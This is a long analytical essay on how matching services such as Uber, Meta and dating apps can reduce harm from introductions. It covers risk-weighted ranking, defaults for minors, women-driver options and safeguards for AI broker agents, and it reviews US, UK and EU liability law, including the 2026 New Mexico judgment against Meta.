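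A ban is easier to enforce against drivers because Uber checks their backgrounds before they can work. Someone banned from a social network can often open another account with a new email address. Neither Olson's report nor Meta's statement gives the number of offenders these schemes have stopped.

When companies share bans, mistakes also do more harm. A driver whom Uber removes after a false complaint could normally still work for Lyft, but a shared ban may shut him out of the whole industry. Lantern reduces this risk by leaving each company to investigate for itself, which takes longer.

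A shared list can include only people a company has already caught. The driver in the Dean case had passed 12 background checks in seven years, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Jury Awards $8.5 Million Damages in Sexual Assault Case*. Companies may also be slow to ban people they have caught. Instagram's former head of safety testified that Meta did not suspend accounts involved in sex trafficking until their 17th violation, according to the school districts' brief, *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*.

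### Never suggesting minors to strangers

A service can rule out a class of pairings before it ranks anyone. For example, it can stop suggesting minors' accounts to adults who aren't already connected to them. This rule doesn't depend on identifying dangerous adults, so it also covers offenders with clean records. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court imposed it on Meta but still allowed adults to search for a particular child by name so that relatives could find each other.

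The rule depends on knowing both people's ages. According to the brief, Meta knew that at least 30% to 40% of teenagers had registered as adults, and some internal estimates were as high as 60%. Suppose a service makes 1,000 suggestions a month that show a teenager to a dangerous adult. If 35% of the teenagers have registered as adults and 20% of the dangerous adults have registered as teenagers, the rule blocks 520 of the suggestions (1,000 × 0.65 × 0.80) and lets the other 480 through.

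Meta also uses software to estimate ages, which should narrow the gap. But in February 2022, it had no estimate for 216 million users.

Unknown ages had already undermined a similar rule about messages. In March 2021, Meta announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who didn't follow them. Eleven months later, staff found that adults were still sending half of the message requests that teenagers received, though that share doesn't show whether the number of requests from adults had fallen. The block let through senders whose age Meta couldn't predict, others who had given no age, and people outside the United States who claimed, perhaps falsely, to be teenagers.

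Meta could close much of this gap by treating everyone of uncertain age as a minor. Some adults would then have to prove their age to use ordinary features. The New Mexico court noted that people near 18 often have a driving licence or a purchase history, while those near 13 usually have neither. The judge declined to order strict checks for the youngest users, partly because the order would bind only Meta and those users would probably move to other platforms.

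Even if a service knew everyone's age, the rule wouldn't protect minors from each other.

### Private accounts by default

A private account hides a teenager's posts from strangers. In 2019, a Meta researcher recommended making all teenagers' accounts private and letting only people they were connected to tag them, mention them or add them to group messages. Defaults matter because people rarely change their settings. According to the brief, only 0.08% of young users had turned on an optional Instagram tool that limits comments and messages from strangers.

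Meta estimated that making teenagers' accounts private by default would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. In 2020, its growth team estimated that the change would lose the company 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. Together, these estimates imply about 2 billion fewer unwanted interactions a year, or roughly 1,300 for every teenage user lost.

That ratio is hard to interpret because an unwanted interaction could be anything from a sexual threat to spam. The brief later describes the yearly total as interactions between adults and minors, but its description of the original estimate doesn't limit the senders to adults. Losing a user hurts Meta but not necessarily the teenager, who might move to another app or spend the time with friends.

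In August 2020, Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching the change. Only the growth team recommended against launching it then, predicting a 2.2% fall in teenage users within five years, and Meta did not go ahead. In March 2021, Meta introduced a weaker version that offered new users under 16 a choice between public and private accounts, with private already selected. It didn't make private accounts the default for all teenagers until late 2024.

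There is little evidence of how much either change achieved. One employee wrote that the 2021 version had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", meaning Meta's measures of abuse. That version may have covered too few teenagers, or the measures may have missed much of the unwanted contact. Meta claims that Teen Accounts reduced unwanted contact but gives no figure. Teen Accounts also changed several settings at once, so even a large fall would not show how much was due to privacy.

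A stranger can get around a private account by persuading the teenager to accept a follow request. A teenager who has registered as an adult doesn't get this protection.

### Changing what the software aims for

Software that ranks suggestions by predicted acceptance can also account for what happens after people accept them. Arvind Narayanan, who testified in New Mexico as an expert on social media algorithms, said Meta could give more weight to safety and well-being. He said it could also ask users more often what they value, and measure that value over the long run instead of in very short experiments.

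A simple version subtracts a penalty for connections that are likely to end in a block:

Score = chance of acceptance × (1 − c × chance of a block after acceptance)

Here c is the number of good connections the service would give up to avoid one that ends in a block. Suppose a user has a 40% chance of accepting Martin and, after accepting, a 5% chance of blocking him. For Nadia, the chances are 30% and 0.5%. Without the penalty, the software ranks Martin first. If c is 10, Martin's score falls to 0.20 and Nadia's to 0.285, so Nadia ranks first. Over 100 suggestions like these, choosing Nadia would reduce the expected number of acceptances from 40 to 30 and the expected number of blocks from 2 to 0.15.

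The software could also score a list of suggestions as a whole. According to the brief, Meta's ranking systems score each post separately and ignore the order in which a user sees them, while companies such as Alibaba and Baidu have successfully scored whole lists. Software that suggests people to a 14-year-old could use this method to allow one unfamiliar adult, such as a local football coach, in a list of ten, but not ten unfamiliar adults.

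Narayanan described what Meta could do but didn't report results from a trial. Chee and colleagues simulated a similar change with good results, but for films rather than people. A penalty based on blocks could also push offenders who patiently win children's trust up the ranking, because those children don't block them.

### Scoring each pairing

A service can also estimate the risk of each pairing and change those with the highest scores. Suppose it makes a million pairings, 10 of which would end in serious harm, and the 1% with the highest scores include 3 of those 10. A random 1% would include 0.1 on average, so the scores are 30 times better than chance at finding harmful pairings. But the service has to change 10,000 pairings to prevent 3 incidents, or about 3,333 for each.

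The threshold determines how many incidents the service prevents and how many harmless pairings it changes. The table adds invented results for a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Share of pairings changed | Pairings changed | Incidents prevented | Changes per incident | Changes per additional incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3 | 3,333 | 4,500 |
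| 10% | 100,000 | 6 | 16,667 | 30,000 |

The last column is the most useful for choosing a threshold. Moving from 1% to 10% prevents 3 more incidents but requires 90,000 more changes, or 30,000 per incident. The average of 16,667 understates how many changes are needed to prevent each of those 3.

The rarer the harm, the more interventions it takes to prevent one incident, even if the software ranks risk equally well. Uber's published rate is one serious assault report per 700,000 trips. At that rate, if flagging 1% of trips caught 30% of cases, Uber would have to change about 23,000 trips to prevent one report.

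### Reassigning people or banning them

Whether 3,333 changes are worth making depends on how each change affects the people involved. If each change makes a passenger wait four more minutes for another driver, preventing one incident adds about 222 hours of waiting across 3,333 people. Many people would accept that. If the service instead banned the driver in every flagged pairing, it could remove thousands of drivers for each incident prevented, almost all of them harmless. A ban should rest on evidence about the driver, such as credible complaints, rather than on a score that partly reflects the hour and the number of bars nearby.

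The calculation assumes that the new pairings are safe. If most of the risk comes from the time and place, the next driver may be almost as dangerous. If it comes from the first driver, he can now pick up someone else. Suppose one of the three offenders assaults his next passenger instead. The service has then prevented a net two incidents, with 5,000 changes for each, and one person has been assaulted who otherwise would not have been. If the service checks only the flagged passengers, it will still count three prevented incidents.

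Reassignment works best when the danger depends on which people are matched. If a driver is likely to attack anyone he finds alone, matching him with someone else only shifts the risk to that person.

Frequent reassignment can also amount to a ban. A driver who works only at night could lose much of his income if the software reassigns a third of his trips, even though nobody has accused him of anything. A service can look for this by counting each driver's reassignments, and can let drivers challenge them.

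### Matching women with women

Uber's option for women to ride with women expanded to the whole United States on March 9, 2026, Olson reports. A woman can request a female driver immediately, book one in advance, or set a preference that makes one more likely. Female drivers can choose to receive requests from female passengers. In 2024, Lyft introduced a similar nationwide option that also includes nonbinary people.

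*Uber rolls out women driver matching nationwide across the US* (2026) reports that people have used the feature on more than 230 million trips worldwide since 2019. It is available to drivers in more than 40 countries but to passengers in only seven. The total doesn't show how many American passengers use the feature or how often Uber can give them a female driver.

About one in five of Uber's American drivers is a woman, so waiting for one probably takes longer. If drivers are scattered at random, the distance to the nearest one is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. The nearest woman would therefore be about 2.2 (√5) times as far away as the nearest driver, and a four-minute wait would become about nine minutes. Uber said waits in its American pilot were "not very different" from normal but declined to give figures. It also warns that waits may sometimes be longer,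 according to IBTimes UK's *Ride Safer*.

Both could be true if women used the option mainly where many female drivers were available. Passengers can also give up and take an ordinary ride, so an average based only on completed trips with female drivers would leave out some of the longest waits. Lindsey Cameron, a management scholar, argues in Knowledge at Wharton's *Uber Launched a Women-Only Service. Will It Work?* that the option needs enough female drivers to meet demand without much longer waits.

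In Uber's own experiments, pairing women with women made rides much safer, but an optional scheme spreads the benefit unevenly. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 drivers and 50 of the 100 passengers were women. If 20 female passengers ask for a female driver and get one, the other 30 all get men. Under random pairing, about 24 of those 30 would get men. If women who have been drinking are less likely to think to ask, the scheme could miss some of those in most danger.

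Some male drivers say the option is unfair. In November 2025, two of them filed a class action against Uber under California's ban on sex discrimination by businesses. They argue that female drivers can serve every passenger while men compete for a smaller pool of passengers, and that the option reinforces a stereotype of men as dangerous. Uber replies that the option serves a recognised public interest in safety. Lyft faces a similar lawsuit.

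The lawsuits seek $4,000 for each male driver, and the number of drivers could reach hundreds of thousands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Men Suing Uber, Lyft Over Women’s Safety Feature Bet on Novel Claim*. Claims for 200,000 drivers would total $800 million. The men's actual loss would depend on how busy the female drivers already were. The option would take work from men if female drivers would otherwise have been idle, but it would mainly change who drove whom if every driver had a passenger anyway.

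### Limits on attention

A limit on new contacts reduces an offender's reach even if the service doesn't know who he is. Suppose 100 dangerous adults each send 200 friend requests a week, while 99% of ordinary users send fewer than 20. A weekly limit of 20 would cut the dangerous adults' requests from 20,000 to 2,000. It would rarely affect ordinary users, though a student in her first week at university might reach it.

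Harm would probably fall by less than 90%, because offenders would save their requests for the children most likely to accept. They could also open ten accounts each and send 20,000 requests again, so the limit has to apply to people and not just to accounts.

A service can also limit the number of requests each person receives. This could relieve crowding, but if a child can receive only five requests a week and the first five get through, persistent strangers could crowd out classmates. Limiting suggestions avoids that problem because the service chooses whom to leave out. In CoupLink's trial, however, the number of matches did not clearly change.

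### Safeguards for broker agents

Most safeguards for broker agents are still proposals, so the case for them rests on how they are expected to work. One proposal is for the agent to get consent from both sides before introducing them. An agent looking for a carer could first describe the hours, the pay and the part of town, without naming the family. If a carer is interested, the agent would ask both sides before exchanging names and contact details. On MoltMatch, a rule like this would have given Jack Luo a chance to object before his agent presented him to possible dates.

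Asking both sides for consent takes time and loses some good introductions. If each side independently agrees 80% of the time, only 64% of introductions go ahead. Consent also gives little protection against a fraudster, who will agree. If an agent asks for approval too often, its user may start to approve requests without reading them.

Mehta and Deshkumar propose asking for human approval only when a task exceeds a risk threshold based on its price, its category or the number of workers it needs. But price and number of workers would miss some of the most worrying tasks. Errands in their data that involved checking on places or people had a median price of $10, and a stalker needs only one worker at a time. Category is more useful, although a poster can disguise it. Mehta and Deshkumar also suggest building approval rules into the software that connects agents to a marketplace, so that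 protection doesn't depend on the marketplace alone.

Identity checks could stop someone from using another person's photographs, as happened with MoltMatch's "June Wu" profile. They also make bans harder to evade. But someone who uses their real name can still harm others, and people without the right documents may lose access to work. The documents also become a risk if each customer collects them separately. A marketplace could reduce that risk by checking them once and telling customers only the result.

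An agent can also limit what it discloses. It might tell a cleaner the size of a flat but withhold the address until the customer hires her, and never mention that the customer lives alone. Withholding such facts isn't enough, because the agent's questions can reveal them, as they did in Alavi and Nozari's headphone test. Sending every provider the same short list of questions would reveal less, but would make it harder to find someone who suits an unusual customer.

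Reviewing related tasks together can expose a harmful project that has been split into tasks that each look harmless. A marketplace could look for repeated requests about one person and also group tasks by the account that receives the results. Some groups would be harmless, such as an estate agent's repeated requests for photographs of one building, so a reviewer would need to ask about the purpose before refusing.

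This review reduces privacy because the marketplace must keep a record of who has asked about whom. Deleting requests sooner would protect privacy better but make the review easier to evade. If the marketplace deletes them after 30 days, a stalker's agent can evade the review by posting one errand every five weeks. Catching an agent that uses several sites would require the sites to share information about customers who may have done nothing wrong.

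### What blocking too much would cost

Strict rules do the most harm to people who have few other ways to meet anyone. If an app stops suggesting strangers, a teenager with 300 school friends loses little, but a gay teenager in a village where he knows no other gay people could lose his best chance of finding a friend who understands him.

The New Mexico court ruled against Meta but accepted that social media helps members of marginalised groups form communities, especially when they lack supportive or safe ones offline. Meta makes a similar argument about teenagers who struggle to find a community elsewhere. Its researchers used this argument in April 2020 to defend leaving default settings unchanged, writing that limits on strangers would prevent "positive connections". According to the brief, Meta's leaders had already made the decision and asked the researchers for a story to justify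 it. This is a good reason to distrust the researchers' note as evidence, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Preventive measures can block many beneficial matches for each harm they prevent. Suppose a rule blocks 100,000 suggestions of strangers to isolated teenagers. Without it, 10 of the suggestions would have led to serious abuse and 2,000 to lasting friendships. The rule therefore prevents 200 friendships for every case of abuse it prevents. Many parents would still choose the rule, even though their children would lose something valuable.

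Blocking only adults could keep more of the friendships. If 1,800 of them would have been with other teenagers and 8 of the 10 abusers were adults, this narrower rule would prevent 8 cases of abuse but also 200 friendships, or 25 for each case of abuse prevented. It again depends on knowing people's ages, since an adult who passes for 15 would remain in the pool.

Risk scores could isolate people further. Software may learn that teenagers with few friends are more likely to be abused, and so suggest fewer people to them. These teenagers would then make friends more slowly, and the software would continue to rate them as vulnerable. A service could test for this by comparing how many friendships isolated teenagers form with and without the safeguard. It could also suggest other teenagers from the same school or a supervised club, rather than suggesting fewer people.

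## Who is legally responsible for a match

Companies have more reason to adopt these safeguards if they must pay for the harm their matches cause. In the United States, whether they must pay depends first on Section 230. A court that applies it usually dismisses the lawsuit before anyone examines how the software worked.

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court used a test from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to decide whether Section 230 protected Meta. Under this test, Section 230 protects a defendant if it runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else supplied the information. Most disputes are about the second condition, which depends on whether the duty the service allegedly broke comes from its role as a publisher.

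Suppose a social network suggests Omar to Lena, and Omar later attacks her. Omar wrote his own profile, but the network decided to show it to Lena. A court will protect the network if it regards this decision as part of publishing Omar's profile. If it instead regards the decision as the network's own conduct, it will let Lena's claim continue, though she must still prove that the network was at fault.

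### Rulings that protected the service

In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a mother sued over the death of her son, Wesley Greer. He had posted on Experience Project, a site for anonymous discussion of shared interests, asking where to buy heroin, and the site emailed him when another user replied. Greer bought heroin containing fentanyl from that user and died from it the next day. His mother argued that the site's software had steered him towards drug groups and alerted him to the dealer. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the recommendations and alerts treated every subject alike and only helped users communicate, so Section 230 applied. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020.

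*Force v. Facebook* (2019) dealt more directly with suggested contacts. Victims of Hamas attacks and relatives of victims alleged that Facebook had helped the group by introducing its supporters to one another. Two of three judges on the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled for Facebook. They reasoned that publishers have always matched material with readers, and that using software to do this well is still publishing.

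The third judge, Robert Katzmann, thought that when Facebook suggests a friend, it sends its own message that two people would probably like to know each other. Neither person wrote that message, and it can create a new relationship. His argument fits recommending people better than the majority's comparison with publishing does, but he was outvoted, and the Supreme Court declined to hear this case too.

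The plaintiff in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025) joined the dating app Grindr at 15 by claiming to be an adult. He alleged that four men he met through it raped him over four days, and he argued that an app that matches adults with children is a defective product. The Ninth Circuit said that preventing such matches would require Grindr to monitor users' information and block their communication, which are a publisher's tasks.

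That reasoning is persuasive when a child has lied about his age, because the app must check whether what he wrote is true. It is weaker when the app already knows both users' ages, because it can leave an adult out of a child's suggestions without reading or removing anything.

### Rulings that let claims go ahead

Omegle paired strangers for text and video chats. In 2014, it paired an 11-year-old girl with a man in his late thirties, who coerced her for years into sending him sexual images. In *A.M. v. Omegle* (2022), a federal judge in Oregon ruled that Section 230 did not bar her claim that the product was defective. The judge reasoned that Omegle could have avoided pairing children with adults without changing users' messages, and that it made the pairing before either person had said anything. Omegle settled with her in November 2023 and shut down.

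Oregon is in the Ninth Circuit, so judges there must now follow *Doe v. Grindr* or explain why their case is different. One possible difference is that Grindr's users choose from profiles, which are content, while Omegle assigned each user a partner. On that view, a service that assigns partners has less protection than one that shows users a list of profiles.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) arose from a car crash that killed three young men at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed. Their parents argued that the feature encouraged dangerous driving. The Ninth Circuit let the claim continue because Snap could have removed the feature without altering anyone's messages. Snap removed it the following month. The case did not involve a match, and it gives only limited help to victims of one. The speed feature was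 dangerous even if nobody communicated, whereas a groomer matched with a child has to talk to the child to cause harm.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok's software had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of a choking "challenge", and she died attempting it. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, ruled that TikTok's choice of videos was its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect that choice. The court sent the case back to the lower court. It suggested that it might have ruled differently if the girl had searched for the video herself. Courts could draw a similar distinction between contacts that a platform suggests and people whom a user looks up by name.

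This reasoning could also help companies, because if a suggestion is the company's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it from government punishment even where Section 230 no longer applies. *Anderson* relied on a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that treated some moderation of feeds as expression. But that ruling did not decide whether the same is true of software that responds only to users' behaviour, which is how many friend suggestions work.

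Other courts have not followed *Anderson*. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit protected Facebook from a claim that its software had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The Supreme Court disposed of *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) without deciding the legal status of recommendations.

### Why Section 230 did not stop New Mexico

The New Mexico Department of Justice based its lawsuit on Meta's own conduct, including recommendations that allegedly directed children's accounts towards predatory adults. The court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in May 2024, before the trial, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. Judge Bryan Biedscheid rejected it again in his August 2026 judgment. He found no binding precedent on a similar case, so he relied on *Lemmon*, *Anderson* and a 2025 ruling in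 which Nevada's highest court let a claim about TikTok's addictive design proceed. He concluded that New Mexico, too, was suing over design and features, not over what users had posted.

None of those three cases involved suggesting one person to another. In discussing Section 230, the judge does not mention *Dyroff*, *Force* or *Doe v. Grindr*, which involved connections between users. Federal appeals court rulings don't bind a New Mexico judge, but two of these came from the court whose test he applied. The Section 230 discussion seems to be the part of the judgment most vulnerable on appeal.

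Meta compared itself to a factory, arguing that a court can order a factory to stop polluting but not to close. The judge accepted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as its pollution. The legal claim was public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with rights that the whole community shares. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan calls the theory the first of its kind.

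This approach made causation easier to prove than it would be for one victim. The state had to show only that Meta's conduct was a significant link in the chain of causes, even if offenders, other companies and conditions in New Mexico also contributed. It did not have to show that a particular suggestion led to a particular assault.

### What Meta may and may not suggest

The judgment states that "in no circumstances may Meta recommend" a minor's account, public or private, to an unconnected adult. Parents can agree to change some of a teenager's default settings, but the judgment gives them no way to lift this ban. Unconnected adults also may not message minors, and an adult whom Meta catches exploiting a child must lose all accounts after the first offence.

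There is no equally explicit ban on suggesting adults to minors. On Facebook, Meta must limit teenagers' friends to other minors by default, which should prevent many such suggestions. Instagram has no equivalent rule, although Meta's 2022 audit found that its software recommended potentially inappropriate adults to teenagers.

The judge left WhatsApp out because it recommends neither people nor content. He accepted that its encryption could endanger teenagers, but decided that the benefits to everyone's privacy outweighed that risk.

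The judge also declined to restrict content recommendations, although he found that they can draw users into harmful loops. He found the state's proposals too vague to measure, and said they would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment by changing how Meta displays other people's posts. He added that restricting only Meta could unfairly damage its business, because rival services recommend content in the same way. He ordered warnings and education instead.

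The judgment therefore treats suggesting a person differently from suggesting a post. But a post can also lead an adult to a child. For example, YouTube's recommendations of family videos in Brazil could do this.

In PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley supported separating children from adults they aren't connected to but was disappointed that the court did not go further on other features. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limited his power to protect children (News From The States, 2026).

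### Penalties, the fund and the appeal

One of the two sums Meta owes is $375 million in civil penalties, which a jury imposed in March 2026 for breaking New Mexico's consumer protection law. The penalty was $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. The jury counted people under 18 who had used the platforms without proper information about the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The penalties therefore punish misleading statements and omissions rather than matches.

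In August, the judge added $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, for a fund to reduce the harm. He cut the state's proposed 15-year programme to five years and reduced the amount further because other companies shared responsibility. The fund pays for services across the state and does not compensate individual children. PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) covers a third sum, $25 billion, from a different New Mexico case about Facebook's privacy claims.

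Meta had already promised to appeal the March verdict and warned of a threat to free speech, according to Fox Business' *Meta vows appeal of 'landmark' social media verdicts*. By August 26, it had not appealed the August judgment but had asked the judge to let it post a $1.8 billion bond, which would stop the state from collecting the money during an appeal, Searchlight New Mexico's *Meta settles with 52 AGs for $17B* reports. Under the judgment, posting a bond would also pause the five-year period for the safety measures. The judgment does not specify whether, during the pause, Meta would have to obey the ban on suggesting minors.

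The same day, Meta settled with 52 other attorneys general, and a federal judge approved the agreement. Adults can't message a teenager or view the teenager's account unless the teenager has chosen to connect with them, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026). The office's summary lists no separate ban on suggesting teenagers' accounts to adults, but an adult who can't view an account would gain little from a suggestion.

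A settlement creates no precedent on Section 230, but the Massachusetts lawsuit had already led to one. In April 2026, the state's highest court ruled that Section 230 does not automatically protect companies from claims about how they design and run their products. That case concerned addictive features, so lawyers could still argue that recommending a person to a user is different.

### Duties in Britain and the European Union

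British and European regulators can act without deciding whether a suggestion counts as publishing or proving that it injured anyone. Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, services must assess and reduce the risk of grooming. Under Ofcom's codes, which took effect in March 2025, services at high risk of grooming and large services at medium risk should by default not suggest children's accounts to other users or prompt children to add suggested contacts. They should also block messages to children from people the children aren't connected to.

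The British rule is broader than New Mexico's because it covers suggestions in both directions, including those between children. Its default is also easier to undo, since a child can change it after seeing information about the risks. A company can use other measures if it can show they meet its legal duties. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom's first fine under the Act, in October 2025, was £20,000 against the message board 4chan for ignoring requests for information. Other early fines concerned age checks on pornography sites. None of these cases tested the rule on suggested contacts.

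The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks that their recommendation software creates for children. It also requires platforms that minors can use to provide them with a high level of privacy and safety, although most small companies are exempt from this requirement.

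In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors that recommended private accounts by default, changes to recommendation software, and a rule that nobody can add a child to a group without the child's explicit consent. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform has met its duty. In May 2024, the Commission opened an investigation of Facebook and Instagram that included the default privacy settings for minors in their recommendation systems. The €120 million fine against X in 2025 concerned other duties, so it gives little guidance on suggested contacts.

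### When an AI agent makes the introduction

Suppose Ruth asks an AI agent to find a carer for her elderly father. The agent searches a marketplace, picks Daniel, writes to him and hires him. Daniel then injures her father. Daniel is responsible for what he did, but he may be unable to pay damages, so the family may also seek damages from the company that developed the agent or from the marketplace. Her father might also have a claim against Ruth.

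American law generally treats a software agent like Ruth's as a tool, not as a legal person that can be held liable. Under the electronic transactions law that most states have adopted, such software can form a contract for its user even if the user never reviewed the deal. Ruth may therefore owe Daniel his wages, but that doesn't make her liable for his violence. A person who hires an independent contractor for risky work usually has to take reasonable care in choosing one. Ruth has a good defence if she asked for a background check and the agent reported that Daniel had passed, but a weaker one if she told it to take the cheapest carer and skip the checks.

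The developer may find it harder than a social network would to rely on Section 230. If the agent tells Ruth that Daniel is "experienced and trustworthy", Daniel may have supplied some facts, but he did not write that assessment. Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for information it helped to create. The developer could reply that the agent only summarised Daniel's profile, and courts have not settled how much an agent can rewrite a user's information before the developer loses protection.

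A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause. In the European Union, new product liability rules apply to software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim can claim for physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm without proving that the developer was careless, but must show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A customer who only lost money to a fraudulent builder would need another kind of claim.

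The marketplace's Section 230 defense is strongest if it only displayed the profile Daniel wrote. The defense is weaker if the marketplace set his pay, assigned him to the job or advertised its own background checks. The marketplace might also face a claim like the one that succeeded in the Dean case if Daniel reasonably appeared to work for it.

A worker who photographs a building without realising that the customer is a stalker normally lacks the knowledge that criminal liability requires. A claim of ignorance is less believable if the worker agrees to find a named woman and report when she leaves home.

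### Foreseeability and knowledge

In a negligence case, the harm must usually be of a foreseeable kind, but the defendant does not need to have foreseen the exact victim or attack. The defendant must also owe the victim a duty to guard against that harm. This duty is often harder to prove, because American law usually doesn't require people to protect strangers from somebody else's crime.

In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a woman's failure-to-warn claim against the owner of Model Mayhem, a networking site for models. She alleged that two men had found her through the site, then drugged and raped her, and that the owner already knew they were using it to find victims. The court reasoned that the owner could have warned users without editing or removing any profile. It did not decide whether the owner had a duty to warn her.

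A company's general knowledge of abuse on its service carries less legal weight. In *M.H. v. Omegle* (2024), another family sued after a stranger on the site coerced an 11-year-old girl into undressing. Congress created an exception to Section 230 for some sex-trafficking claims in 2018, but the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, ruled that it required actual knowledge of the trafficking in question. The family had shown mainly that Omegle knew predators used its service.

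The Supreme Court took a narrow view of aiding and abetting in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which concerned recommendations of terrorist content. It ruled that running the same software for everyone, while knowing that some users were terrorists, was not enough to show that social media companies had knowingly helped with an attack.

A risk score falls between general and specific knowledge. Uber's score of 0.81 for Dean's trip, for example, could matter in a negligence case if a safer driver was nearby. The problem is harder when a broker agent finds a carer's conviction during its search, because the developer's employees may never see it. If courts don't count the agent's finding as the developer's knowledge, a company could avoid responsibility by removing people from the process.

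### Should services be liable?

Supporters of liability can point out that only the service sees both sides of a match and can change it. The victim usually can't check the other person's record or learn why the software chose that person. Prevention may also cost far less than the injury. In the earlier example, a service had to change 3,333 pairings to prevent one serious incident. If each change costs the people involved $5 in lost time, preventing one costs about $17,000. A company that never pays for injuries has little financial reason to accept even that cost.

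Opponents reply that the offender might have found the same victim without a suggestion, and that a jury looking back at one terrible match will not see the thousands of good ones. Liability could also make companies too cautious. A network that must pay for a harmful introduction, but earns almost nothing from a lasting friendship, has reason to stop suggesting strangers. That would hurt isolated people, such as a gay teenager in a village, more than it would hurt Meta. Companies might also stop introducing members of unpopular political or religious groups, even though they have every right to meet.

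Small services would suffer most. Suppose a site that introduces hikers to one another earns $60,000 a year, and defending a lawsuit through trial costs $150,000. One lawsuit could close the site even if the site would have won. Section 230 helps such a site mainly by ending weak cases early. Exempting small companies would solve part of this problem, but the exemption should probably depend on the number of users, because a company with hardly any staff can have millions of them, as Omegle did.

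Making liability depend on what a company knows could also discourage companies from looking for danger, since a study like Meta's from 2019 can become evidence against them. They would have less reason to avoid such studies if liability depended on what they should have known. Courts could also refuse to treat a safety study as proof of fault when the company acted on its findings.

The case for liability is strongest when a company has a specific warning about a person or a pairing, or would have had one after reasonable checks, and could easily have changed the match. Under that standard, Grindr might still have won, because the boy had claimed to be an adult and the ruling did not depend on any warning about the four men. Instagram would have found it much harder to defend suggesting children to accounts that its own staff had labelled as groomers.
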